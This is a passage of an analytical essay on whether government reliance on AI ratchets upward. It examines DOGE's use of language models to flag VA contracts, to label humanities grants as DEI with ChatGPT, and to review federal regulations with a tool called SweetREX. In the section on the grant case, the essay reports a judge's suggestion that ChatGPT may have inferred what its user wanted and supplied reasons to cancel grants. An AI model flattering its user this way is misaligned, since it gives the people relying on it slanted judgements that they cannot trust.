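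Heckman also explains the distinction with urns. Suppose each person has an urn, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls to it. People who have drawn red before will then draw it more often. But the same pattern appears if some people start with more red balls and the contents never change. An agency that automates one task in 2024 and another in 2025 could fit either description. The first project may have driven out the staff who would have done the second task by hand, or the agency may have had the same enthusiastic director in both years.

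Tracking agencies over several years and comparing each with its own baseline would help distinguish a ratchet from ordinary adoption. Accidental differences in when agencies got the software would provide even better evidence. Suppose a supplier could only deliver its software gradually and did so in alphabetical order. If the agencies that got it first still delegated more three years after every agency had it, the early delegation itself would be the likely cause.

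### Four other explanations

Constant pressure can look much like a ratchet. Governments that always want to save money may hand over a few more tasks every year, even if no handover makes the next one more likely. At least four other explanations could account for part of the same pattern.

The simplest alternative explanation is that a useful tool is spreading. This is hard to exclude because useful tools can also weaken old skills and become expensive to remove. Few finance ministries could quickly go back to paper ledgers, yet nobody thinks they are trapped by spreadsheets. The tests of scope, capacity and reversal could therefore all come out positive for a tool that people would freely choose again. But if usefulness explains the spread, late adopters should catch up with early ones, and offices should drop the tool where it performs badly. If offices keep it for decisions that it handles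 worse than their former staff did, usefulness becomes a poor explanation.

AI may instead be a tool of *a political programme*. A government that wants to cut grants, rules or staff can use AI to do it quickly. Delegation then grows because the government orders it, and experienced staff leave because the government wanted fewer of them. An investigator could check whether staff numbers fell as much in offices without AI. If they did, the software probably didn't cause the loss. Heckman describes an urn for this case too, in which someone replaces some of the balls after each draw regardless of which colour came up. Each draw helps predict later ones, but less and less as time goes on. Delegation that depends on a programme should similarly fade after the programme loses its sponsor.

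Some delegation may exist mainly for publicity. A government can announce that AI is making decisions when the system only drafts letters or does nothing at all. The announcement then suggests that AI's role has grown greatly, although the same officials read the same files as before. One can test this by asking which decisions came out differently because of the system. Publicity may still have some effect, since people who believe AI will take over a task may stop training for it.

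The last possibility is *a passing fashion*. Agencies copy each other because ministers expect them to have an AI project, and many of the projects end when the pilot money runs out. At first this would resemble reinforcement, because each adoption encourages others. But the encouragement wears off, and agencies can easily give up their projects. A fashion should therefore leave many small, quiet cancellations that needed no court or parliamentary inquiry.

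More than one explanation can be true of the same system at different times. A political programme could start the delegation, and a ratchet could then keep it in place because the staff who used to do the work have left. Pierson describes histories like this, in which an event sets off a pattern that continues after the event ends. The best time to look for a ratchet is therefore when the original reason for delegating disappears, such as when the sponsor leaves office or the budget crisis ends. If officials then want to stop but find it too difficult, that is good evidence of a ratchet. If nobody tries to stop, officials may like the tool or have more urgent things to do.

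### Scandals and short records

Most of what outsiders know about automated decisions comes from scandals and lawsuits. Courts and journalists document systems that hurt people, but when an office quietly stops using a program, the only record may be a contract that wasn't renewed. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* acknowledges this bias in its own six cases.

If outsiders hear about lawsuits more often than quiet cancellations, ending a system can look far slower than it usually is. Suppose governments end 100 systems, 90 of which managers stop after one month and ten of which end after five-year lawsuits. The average reversal takes 6.9 months. If outsiders hear of all ten lawsuits but only two of the cancellations, the average among the cases they know about is roughly 50 months.

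Known cases can also leave out a ratchet if the system works tolerably well, because its errors go unnoticed, the old staff retire without complaint, and nobody sues. Huang and Vishnoi's model is a reason to examine such systems, because in it reliance grows fastest when the AI does much better work than the people using it.

Carnegie UK (2022) identified 61 occasions on which governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled or paused automated decision systems. The list is good evidence that reversals happen, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out the systems that continued. Sixty-one reversals would be strong evidence against a ratchet if governments had run 100 such systems, but weak evidence if they had run 10,000. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of systems compiled as each one started, before anyone knew its outcome.

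The other difficulty is that three years is a short period. It may include only one change of government, or none, so there are few chances to see what happens when a sponsor leaves. Offices also lose skills slowly unless they dismiss staff. If 5 per cent of an office's experienced readers retire each year and nobody replaces them, 14 per cent will have gone after three years and 40 per cent after ten. A healthy result on the capacity test in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of capacity in 2034. The AI also kept changing between 2024 and 2026, so an office that delegated more in the third year may have been responding to a better model.

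Pierson admits that path dependence is hard to test with few cases, because researchers have to follow several causes through time. Among other things, he suggests looking for evidence at intermediate stages, before anyone knows the end result. Staff numbers, checking times and contract terms can change within three years, even if lock-in takes twenty. Evidence against a ratchet can also appear sooner than evidence for one. If an office has relied on a system for two years and then returns the work to people within a few weeks, with little expense or difficulty, there was no ratchet in that office during those two years. If an office hasn't yet tried to stop using a system, its continued use is almost no evidence either way.

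## What did AI decide when DOGE cut contracts and grants?

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran in its first months, began work in January 2025 with orders from President Donald Trump to cut federal spending, staff and rules. In February, an executive order gave agencies thirty days to review their contracts and grants. That spring, DOGE employees used language models to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and grants to end at the National Endowment for the Humanities.

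The evidence on the endowment is much better than the evidence on the VA, because a lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Most of what outsiders know about the VA comes from leaked code and interviews.

### A script written in a day

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company, started at DOGE on 17 March 2025. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained his code and the contracts it flagged, and reports that he had no experience of health care or government. He finished the first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write it. The VA said it had 76,000 contracts, while Lavingia put the number at 90,000. He said that reviewing so many by hand in thirty days was "not possible".

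He could not have reviewed all 76,000 contracts himself by the deadline, but the department might have been able to. At twenty minutes per file, the time allowed in the hypothetical grant office, the work would take about 25,000 hours, or a month for roughly 160 people. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, although most worked in hospitals and clinics. The deadline made a shortcut attractive, but it didn't require the department to rely on a newcomer's script.

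The script ran each contract through a language model twice, first to extract basic facts, such as the contract number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both times, the model saw only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contained little more than summary information. OpenAI's models could by then process more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

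The first pass made large errors in contract values. In a separate analysis of the prompt, ProPublica counted around 1,100 contracts that the model valued at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values would total more than $37 billion. The script didn't need a language model for this step, because public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

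The second pass applied a test that the prompt never made clear. Lavingia told the model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". It flagged internet service for VA offices, on the grounds that connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The first pass had filled every field for that contract with "not found". A person would probably have opened the contract at that point, but the model's stated reason for flagging it was that, without evidence of direct clinical support, it met the criteria for cancellation.

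The prompt also listed work that the VA could supposedly do itself, and the script flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. The department had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia conceded that outside firms might do some of this work better.

People at DOGE influenced how many contracts the script flagged. ProPublica found that the prompt's only corrections for past errors were for contracts the script had failed to flag. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough". Nobody seems to have added a correction for contracts like those for the ceiling lifts.

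### From 2,000 flags to 600 cancellations

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia listed them above the other contracts and gave the list to VA employees. He told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review", and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

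VA employees described a less careful process. Many said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited such justifications to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or roughly forty words.

The deadline and the character limit came before Lavingia's tool and concerned earlier lists of contracts that DOGE wanted to cancel. DOGE could therefore rush officials without any help from a language model. These limits don't show how people checked the AI's work or how long anyone had to review Lavingia's list in April. But the office had allowed a few hours in February, and it had no obvious reason to allow weeks for the later list.

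The totals give some support to Lavingia's account. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. Even if all of them were on his list, at least 1,400 flagged contracts were still in place when ProPublica published its findings in June 2025. So the script's output didn't take effect automatically, and somebody was either choosing which flagged contracts to cancel or had not yet got to the rest.

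It is much less certain how many of the 600 cancellations began with the script. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments. The true number of matches could be anywhere from about 24 to nearly 600, because the VA had not given details of what it had cancelled, even to Democrats in Congress who pressed for them. A match also doesn't prove that the flag caused the cancellation, since officials might have picked the same contract anyway. Settling this would require a record of which flags the reviewers accepted or rejected and what else they had read.

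The VA called the review a "commonsense precedent" but declined to say whether it would keep using the tool. Lavingia published the script, and some contractors wrote to ask him how to protect their contracts. DOGE dismissed him less than two months into the job, after he gave a magazine interview.

### One question about each grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, has funded research, archives, museums and public education since 1965. It rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could remember only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, and the examples he recalled involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

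In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her 143-page opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes what happened and why it was illegal.

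People did the first round of sorting. Executive orders from January 2025 told agencies to stop funding "gender ideology", environmental justice and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include historically excluded groups. The endowment's staff rated every grant since January 2021 by its connection to these subjects, as low, medium, high or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants the agency might end.

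Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, which Cavanaugh suggested the government could presumably claw back. McDonald understood the aim was "a clean slate".

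After Wolfson sent over the staff ratings on 13 March, Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He entered each grant's short description from the spreadsheet with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

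Almost any humanities project relates to diversity or inclusion if any connection counts. ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related because the work celebrated the period's architecture and culture. It also classified a new edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome as related. For a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities, its explanation only restated the project description and added "#DEI".

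McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone would explain many of the answers, and some of the answers were no. ChatGPT answered no for a project that invited veterans and others in West Texas to discuss literature about war, explaining that the project focused on veterans. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans. McMahon uses these two answers to show that ethnicity made the difference.

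Lavingia's prompt for the VA script also told the model to flag contracts related to DEI and left the term undefined, but the script flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages of a contract were unlikely to mention the subject. Both agencies used OpenAI's models, but at the other agency the models found DEI in hundreds of places. The difference probably came more from what the two offices gave the models to read, and what they asked, than from any leaning in the models.

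### McDonald's name at the bottom

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent McDonald the resulting lists, which had a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale" for each grant. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales, and later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end.

On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that where a rationale showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation and added more grants that the staff had rated as not applicable.

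DOGE then drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the endowment. The government argued in court that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon didn't believe it. McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones, and other officials at the endowment had told grant holders at the time that DOGE was responsible.

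In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald kept formal authority while Fox and Cavanaugh had real authority. The main transfer of authority in the case was therefore from one official to two others, and it would have been just as complete if they had not used AI.

The grant holders never saw ChatGPT's explanations. The version of the notice that McMahon reproduces doesn't mention DEI. It cites the President's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities, and asserts without details that the recipient had failed to comply with the grant's terms. A grant holder therefore had no way of knowing to object that, for example, a colonial house had nothing to do with DEI. The court didn't know about the explanations at first either, because the government produced 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. The government produced about 3,700 more after McMahon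 ordered it to.

### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon found the terminations illegal for three reasons. DOGE had no legal power to end the grants, because Congress had given authority over the endowment's funding to its chairperson, not to DOGE. The terminations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had punished grant holders for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection to the Biden administration. Finally, they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to end.

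If people had answered Fox's question instead of ChatGPT, DOGE would still have lacked the power to act on the answers, and the question would still have singled out a viewpoint. Fox had already used a keyword list to sort grants by race and sexual orientation before he used ChatGPT. ChatGPT's main legal significance was as a source of evidence, because it had produced hundreds of short written statements that a grant counted as DEI for concerning Black, Jewish or Asian American people, or women.

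In its defence, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to that of lawyers who blame AI for the fictitious cases in their briefs. She held that once officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

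Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step". The government couldn't name one grant that he had kept after reading the explanation and disagreeing with it. At his deposition he defended several of the labels, including the one on a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labour.

McMahon plainly thought many of ChatGPT's answers were absurd, and she gives several pages of examples. But she writes that it didn't matter whether the labels were coherent, because singling out grants for disfavoured ideas was illegal either way. Her ruling therefore doesn't establish that poor screening by AI is illegal in itself.

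The plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", a standard in the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which American courts review most agency decisions. That claim would have let the court ask whether a one-line answer about a short description was an adequate basis for ending a grant, but McMahon left it undecided. Emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear the claim, and the plaintiffs had already won everything it could have given them. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on whether terminations would stand if an agency head with the legal power to end grants applied a lawful criterion but wrote a careless prompt.

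### Thirteen months later

The court declared the terminations void, permanently barred the government from acting on them and ordered it to withdraw the notices. The court did not order the endowment to pay anyone. Claims for money under a grant agreement may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot decide the constitutional questions.

On 25 July 2025, McMahon had partly granted the plaintiffs' request, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her order suspended the terminations and stopped the endowment from committing the money elsewhere while the case continued. But it didn't require the endowment to pay out the grants, and in May 2026 she wrote that the terminations were still in effect.

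The endowment began to restore the grants after the final ruling, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the case. This came too late for some recipients. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant to work from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 on a book about a temple theft. The ruling came a week after that period ended. She says the endowment had required her to take a year's leave from her job.

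Restored grants also need staff to manage them, but McMahon had dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about closed programmes and staff cuts at the endowment in her 2025 decision. The American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of scholarly organisations, appealed against the dismissal that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The appeals court refused in September to speed up the appeal.

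DOGE took three weeks to get from its first meeting with the endowment's leaders to the termination notices. Reversing the terminations took thirteen months and a class action. The difficulty came from the government's defence of the terminations and from the limits on what each court could order, and it would have been much the same if Fox had not used ChatGPT. The case therefore doesn't show that the use of AI is hard to reverse. The plaintiffs were reversing a set of decisions, and nobody had to remove software, break a contract with a supplier or retrain reviewers.

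### How much difference the answers made

The numbers in McMahon's opinion allow a rough estimate of how much a DEI label mattered. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. It had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, and the other 420 or so had no such mark. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so spared grants must all have been unmarked.

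There were therefore about 460 unmarked grants, and DOGE cancelled 91 per cent of them. A DEI label raised a grant's chance of cancellation from roughly nine in ten to certainty. This estimate is crude because the counts are approximate and the unmarked grants may have differed in other ways that affected their chances. Some of the labels may also have come from the staff ratings rather than ChatGPT. Even so, it is hard to argue that ChatGPT decided the fate of many grants, because DOGE cancelled most of those without a DEI label too.

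DOGE also did not need ChatGPT's speed. Fox's spreadsheet held about 1,160 descriptions. At two minutes each, he and Cavanaugh could have divided them up and read them all in two and a half working days.

ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for the cuts. Fox testified that he used it "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was asking for an argument more than a judgement. The column of explanations made the list look like the result of reviewing each grant, when the plan from the start had been to cancel as many of the previous administration's grants as possible. The explanations also made the list easier to attack. McDonald used their weakness to argue for sparing some grants, and the plaintiffs later used their wording to prove discrimination.

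This arguably understates ChatGPT's role. Fox apparently accepted every yes, so the model had real authority over the labels, and under Cavanaugh's rule a yes was enough to end a grant. The labels made little difference only because DOGE cancelled nearly everything else too. If it had wanted to keep half of the grants without a DEI label, about 530 of the 1,057 labelled grants would have survived had they not been labelled, and ChatGPT's answers would have decided many of those cases. An agency with more moderate aims could therefore delegate more to the same tool, with the same prompt and the same lack of checking.

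The VA review was closer to that situation. Most contracts were going to continue, and there were too many for a small team to read, so a flag could draw attention to a contract that nobody had thought of cancelling. Lavingia's script had more opportunity to change outcomes than ChatGPT did at the endowment, although the evidence ties it to only two dozen cancellations. At both agencies, political appointees had decided to make large cuts before anyone wrote a prompt, and the VA had begun cutting before Lavingia arrived. This fits the explanation of AI as a tool of a political programme better than it fits the ratchet explanation.

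The two cases are relevant mainly to the review and reversal tests, and neither confirms a ratchet. Fox did not check ChatGPT's answers even at the start, so there was no checking to decline. The long lawsuit showed how hard it was to undo decisions, not how hard it would be to end delegation. The cases offer only a hint that the scope of delegation grows. A VA official proposed in March 2025 to use AI to speed up disability claims, and DOGE later built a tool for reviewing regulations, but a government set on cuts would probably have tried both anyway.

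## What became of the plan to review federal regulations with AI?

DOGE's most ambitious use of AI was a plan to review about 200,000 federal regulations and remove half of them by 20 January 2026, a year after Trump returned to office. Agencies fell far short of that target, and no public record connects any completed repeal to the tool DOGE built for the review.

In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to work with DOGE and check all their regulations against the law and his policies, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), an annual survey from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. The background was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. In a later memorandum, Trump argued that recent Supreme Court decisions allowed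 agencies to repeal certain rules immediately, without consulting the public.

### Thirty-six hours per section

The Washington Post obtained slides dated 1 July 2025 in which DOGE set out its plan. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reproduces much of the newspaper's report. DOGE claimed that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to make decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed that the department had recently used an AI tool to review hundreds, and perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulations.

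DOGE also claimed that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. That figure doesn't show how many repeals there were or who chose which rules to repeal.

The Western Journal's *DOGE Unleashes AI to Dismantle 200K Regulations* reports DOGE's estimate that people would need 3.6 million hours to do the whole job. DOGE also estimated that the tool would save 93 per cent of that time, but The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* notes that it wasn't clear how DOGE had arrived at this figure.

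Both figures can be reconstructed from records that HUD later released under the Freedom of Information Act. A slide in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) gives average hours "per regulatory section". Without AI, a lawyer would spend ten hours each on drafting the proposal, public comments and the final rule. With AI, these tasks would take 30 minutes, 12 minutes and 30 minutes. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives combined totals for lawyers and policy staff of 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 with it, a saving of 93 per cent. FedScoop takes these as the hours for comments alone, but the slide lists only ten hours for comments. Multiplying 36 hours by the 100,000 regulations that DOGE expected to remove gives exactly 3.6 million hours. The "regulations" in the plan were therefore almost certainly sections, the numbered provisions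 that make up a rule.

These hours were guesses. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comments were "wildly incorrect", because reviewing them often took weeks. If a lawyer had ten hours for 100,000 comments, each comment would get about a third of a second. If the same comments covered a rule with fifty sections, the lawyer would have 500 hours, or 18 seconds per comment. DOGE had also scheduled the comment software for August and the final-rule software for September, so part of the saving was a forecast for unfinished software.

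### What the model read

The system appears in HUD's records as SweetREX, named after Christopher Sweet, the DOGE associate who developed it. The reviewer guide combines that name with "Deregulation AI Decision Tool", so the two names probably refer to versions of one system. It ran mainly on Google's Gemini model.

For each section, the software looked up the statutes that the published regulations cite as their legal authority and fetched their text from a congressional website. The model received the section, the statutes and more than 8,000 words of instructions. It then filled in a spreadsheet row with a yes or no under "Statutorily Required", an explanation, and any clauses to delete if the rest of the section was worth keeping.

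The instructions contained nine criteria. Four were legal, such as whether the rule had a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Three concerned policy: whether a rule's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits, whether it impeded innovation or economic development, and whether it unduly burdened business. The last two covered rules that merely repeated a statute and rules that treated people differently by race. The three policy criteria are unrelated to whether a statute requires a rule, since a required rule can still be expensive.

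The legal question was whether a statute required a rule, which is narrower than whether the statute permitted it. Congress often gives an agency a goal and leaves the details to it. Suppose a statute tells HUD to protect borrowers from misleading loans, and HUD responds by making lenders fill in a one-page summary. The statute doesn't require that page, but it may well permit it. If a reviewer asks only whether the statute requires the page, a lawful rule becomes a candidate for deletion.

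The former Labor Department official doubted that a language model could make reasoned judgements under *Loper Bright*, which is vague about how Congress can leave such choices to agencies. That objection may weaken as models improve. However, HUD's slide on the model's inputs lists only legal authorities, so even a better model would lack court decisions and the agency's original reasons for a rule.

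One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors. The employee said that in a couple of places it had classified a rule's wording as outside the statute because "the AI read the language wrong". A single anonymous account isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it does show that at least one person checked the tool's findings against the law and caught mistakes. Fox never did this with ChatGPT's answers about grants.

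### Deletion as the default

Policy staff marked each of the tool's findings "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". They used "exclude" for sections that another procedure already covered. HUD's guide told them to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". To keep a section against the tool's recommendation, staff had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, but they needed only about one sentence to delete a section that the tool would have kept. Rewriting a section instead of deleting it was "a last resort".

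This arrangement falls between a system that recommends and one whose decisions stand unless an official objects. An overworked reviewer who accepted every row would have produced a plan to delete whatever the tool had flagged, but that plan had no legal force. Once staff had finished, the software drafted the repeal documents, and lawyers had to edit them and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews draft rules. After public comment, the software would group the arguments, lawyers would choose which ones to address, and a draft of the final rule would arrive by email within minutes.

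Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) quotes DOGE's assurance that policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions". The foundation favours deregulation and sees great potential in the AI tool, but wonders whether agencies will live up to that assurance.

HUD's speed doesn't show whether staff read the sections properly. At twenty minutes per section, reading all 1,083 would take 361 hours, which four or five people could do in two weeks. Knowing how often they disagreed with the tool would help, but HUD told the Post that it wouldn't disclose specifics.

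Lawyers were probably the scarcer resource. HUD's legal office had lost 39 per cent of its staff by June 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). DOGE was therefore offering to send more drafts to fewer lawyers. In its guide, it promised lawyers' help with the policy review only "at times" and "when they are available".

### Sections, rules and actions

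The most detailed public count of deregulation comes from OIRA, which reported 646 "deregulatory actions" across 28 agencies in the administration's first eight months. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines that total. It includes 428 actions on guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which agencies can withdraw without a formal procedure. Only the other 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force.

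None of these numbers is directly comparable with DOGE's target, because they count different things. For example, if an agency withdraws two guidance letters and issues one rule that deletes 40 sections, its work counts as three actions, one rule or 40 sections, depending on the unit. The Daily Beast mixed up the units when it reported that DOGE had deleted more than a thousand regulations. DOGE had claimed only "decisions" on 1,083 sections, and some of those decisions may have been to keep the section.

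Dividing 646 by 100,000, which gives 0.6 per cent, is therefore not a valid measure of the plan's progress. The count also stops several months before the January deadline. Still, the 218 changes to the code would have had to remove about 460 sections each to reach the target, and most of them only tidied the code. The Department of Agriculture, for example, took credit for cutting tobacco rules whose programmes Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. A language model could help find such rules, but an agency also knows which of its programmes have closed.

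The number of pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of proposals, rules and notices, is even less informative. The journal records what agencies publish in a year, not what remains in force, so its fall from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025 does not show that the government abolished two-fifths of its regulations. Repeals also add pages, so a serious attempt to repeal 100,000 sections would probably have increased the count sharply.

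The choice of comparison year also matters, because 2024 was the last full year of a presidency, when agencies hurry to finish their rules. The page count for 2025 was still low compared with the first years of Biden's term (74,532 pages) and Trump's previous term (97,874). The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that agencies mainly slowed down the production of new rules and left most of the important old ones alone.

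### Looking for one traceable repeal

The legal advocacy group Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department for records on their use of AI, as it explains in *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*. It also obtained the SweetREX documents. Someone familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither they nor the Federal Register make clear whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. The department's public inventory of AI systems doesn't list SweetREX, and its press office didn't answer questions about whether HUD had ever deployed the tool.

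HUD tried to remove at least two rules in this period, but no public evidence links either effort to SweetREX. In January 2026 it proposed to rescind its regulations on housing practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. The proposal followed an executive order on the same subject, according to *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (Orrick, 2026), so HUD had a reason to act without any software. HUD also rescinded a Covid-era eviction rule without notice and comment. Nonprofit groups sued, then dropped the case in March 2026 after HUD agreed to delay the change, according to *HUD Delays Eviction Rule Change, Nonprofits Drop Lawsuit* (Foretek, 2026).

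No repeal can therefore be traced to the tool, but it could have played a part in some. Once a lawyer has edited a draft, a reader can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the first version. If DOGE's claim was true, the consumer bureau is the most likely place to find AI-drafted repeals.

It is also unclear whether anyone still uses SweetREX. Public Citizen, a consumer group, describes it as still in development in August 2025. DOGE closed as an office that autumn. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said that DOGE's principles, including deregulation, remained active, according to a summary of HousingWire's *DOGE may be dead, but its deregulatory housing agenda lives on*. His office took over much of DOGE's work, though not necessarily SweetREX.

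### Why the deadline was out of reach

A shortage of staff time probably didn't stop the plan. DOGE estimated that 100,000 sections would take 2.4 hours each, or 240,000 hours in total. About 200 people could have done that work between 1 July and 20 January. Even if the estimate was five times too low, the government could have found the 1,000 people needed.

The legal procedure was harder to shorten, because software can summarise public comments in minutes but can't make people submit them sooner. An agency usually has to repeal a rule the same way it makes one, by publishing a proposal, letting the public comment, considering the comments and publishing a final rule with reasons. OIRA could take up to 120 days to review a draft, so a proposal that reached it on 1 July might come out at the end of October. A sixty-day comment period would then last until late December, and the agency could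 settle its final rule only after that.

Agencies had some shortcuts for changing rules, whether or not they used AI. A "direct final rule" takes effect without a separate proposal if nobody raises a serious objection, but HUD's guide limited it to routine and uncontroversial changes. In October 2025, OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, encouraged agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules they considered "facially unlawful", and promised to review those repeals within 14 days and other well-documented ones within 28.

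The shortcuts carry risks, as the lawsuit over HUD's eviction rule showed. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that the administration's attempts to get around the legal procedure generally "don't stick".

Courts can also strike down a repeal if the agency's reasons are poor. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out that an agency must usually defend its decision with the reasoning it published, so a model's mistake in a final rule could undo the whole repeal. It also asks whether an agency has properly considered a comment if an AI system summarised it and drafted the reply. After McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants, Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* warned that agencies would face similar legal risks if they let language models decide what goes into their rules.

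Staff review may have slowed the plan further, since HUD's employees found errors. But there is no evidence of how long the review took, and an agency in a hurry could have shortened it, unlike a lawsuit.

### From deleting rules to writing them

By early 2026 the Department of Transportation was planning to use AI to draft new rules. ProPublica reports that in December 2025 the department showed more than 100 employees how its version of Gemini could draft a proposed rule. The presenter suggested that AI could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposal, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

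Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts ready for OIRA within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he told colleagues in January, according to meeting notes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

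Other agencies use AI mainly to handle public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, summarises a report that several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using or testing it for this. Officials delegate little when AI only sorts comments by topic, but they delegate more if they read only the model's summary. Skerry (2026), writing for Public Citizen, wants the government to keep AI out of rulemaking altogether, but acknowledges that agencies already use it there.

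The transport plan resembles DOGE's in that both were meant to automate the drafting and leave the editing to staff, and both relied on Gemini. Horton said that the transport plan wasn't in the works when he left in August 2025, a month after the Post published DOGE's slides, so DOGE's plan could have inspired it. But no public evidence shows that the department used SweetREX, its instructions or the people who built it. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plans to draft rules with AI at other agencies, and one dismissed the department's claim to be leading the way as "very much a marketing thing".

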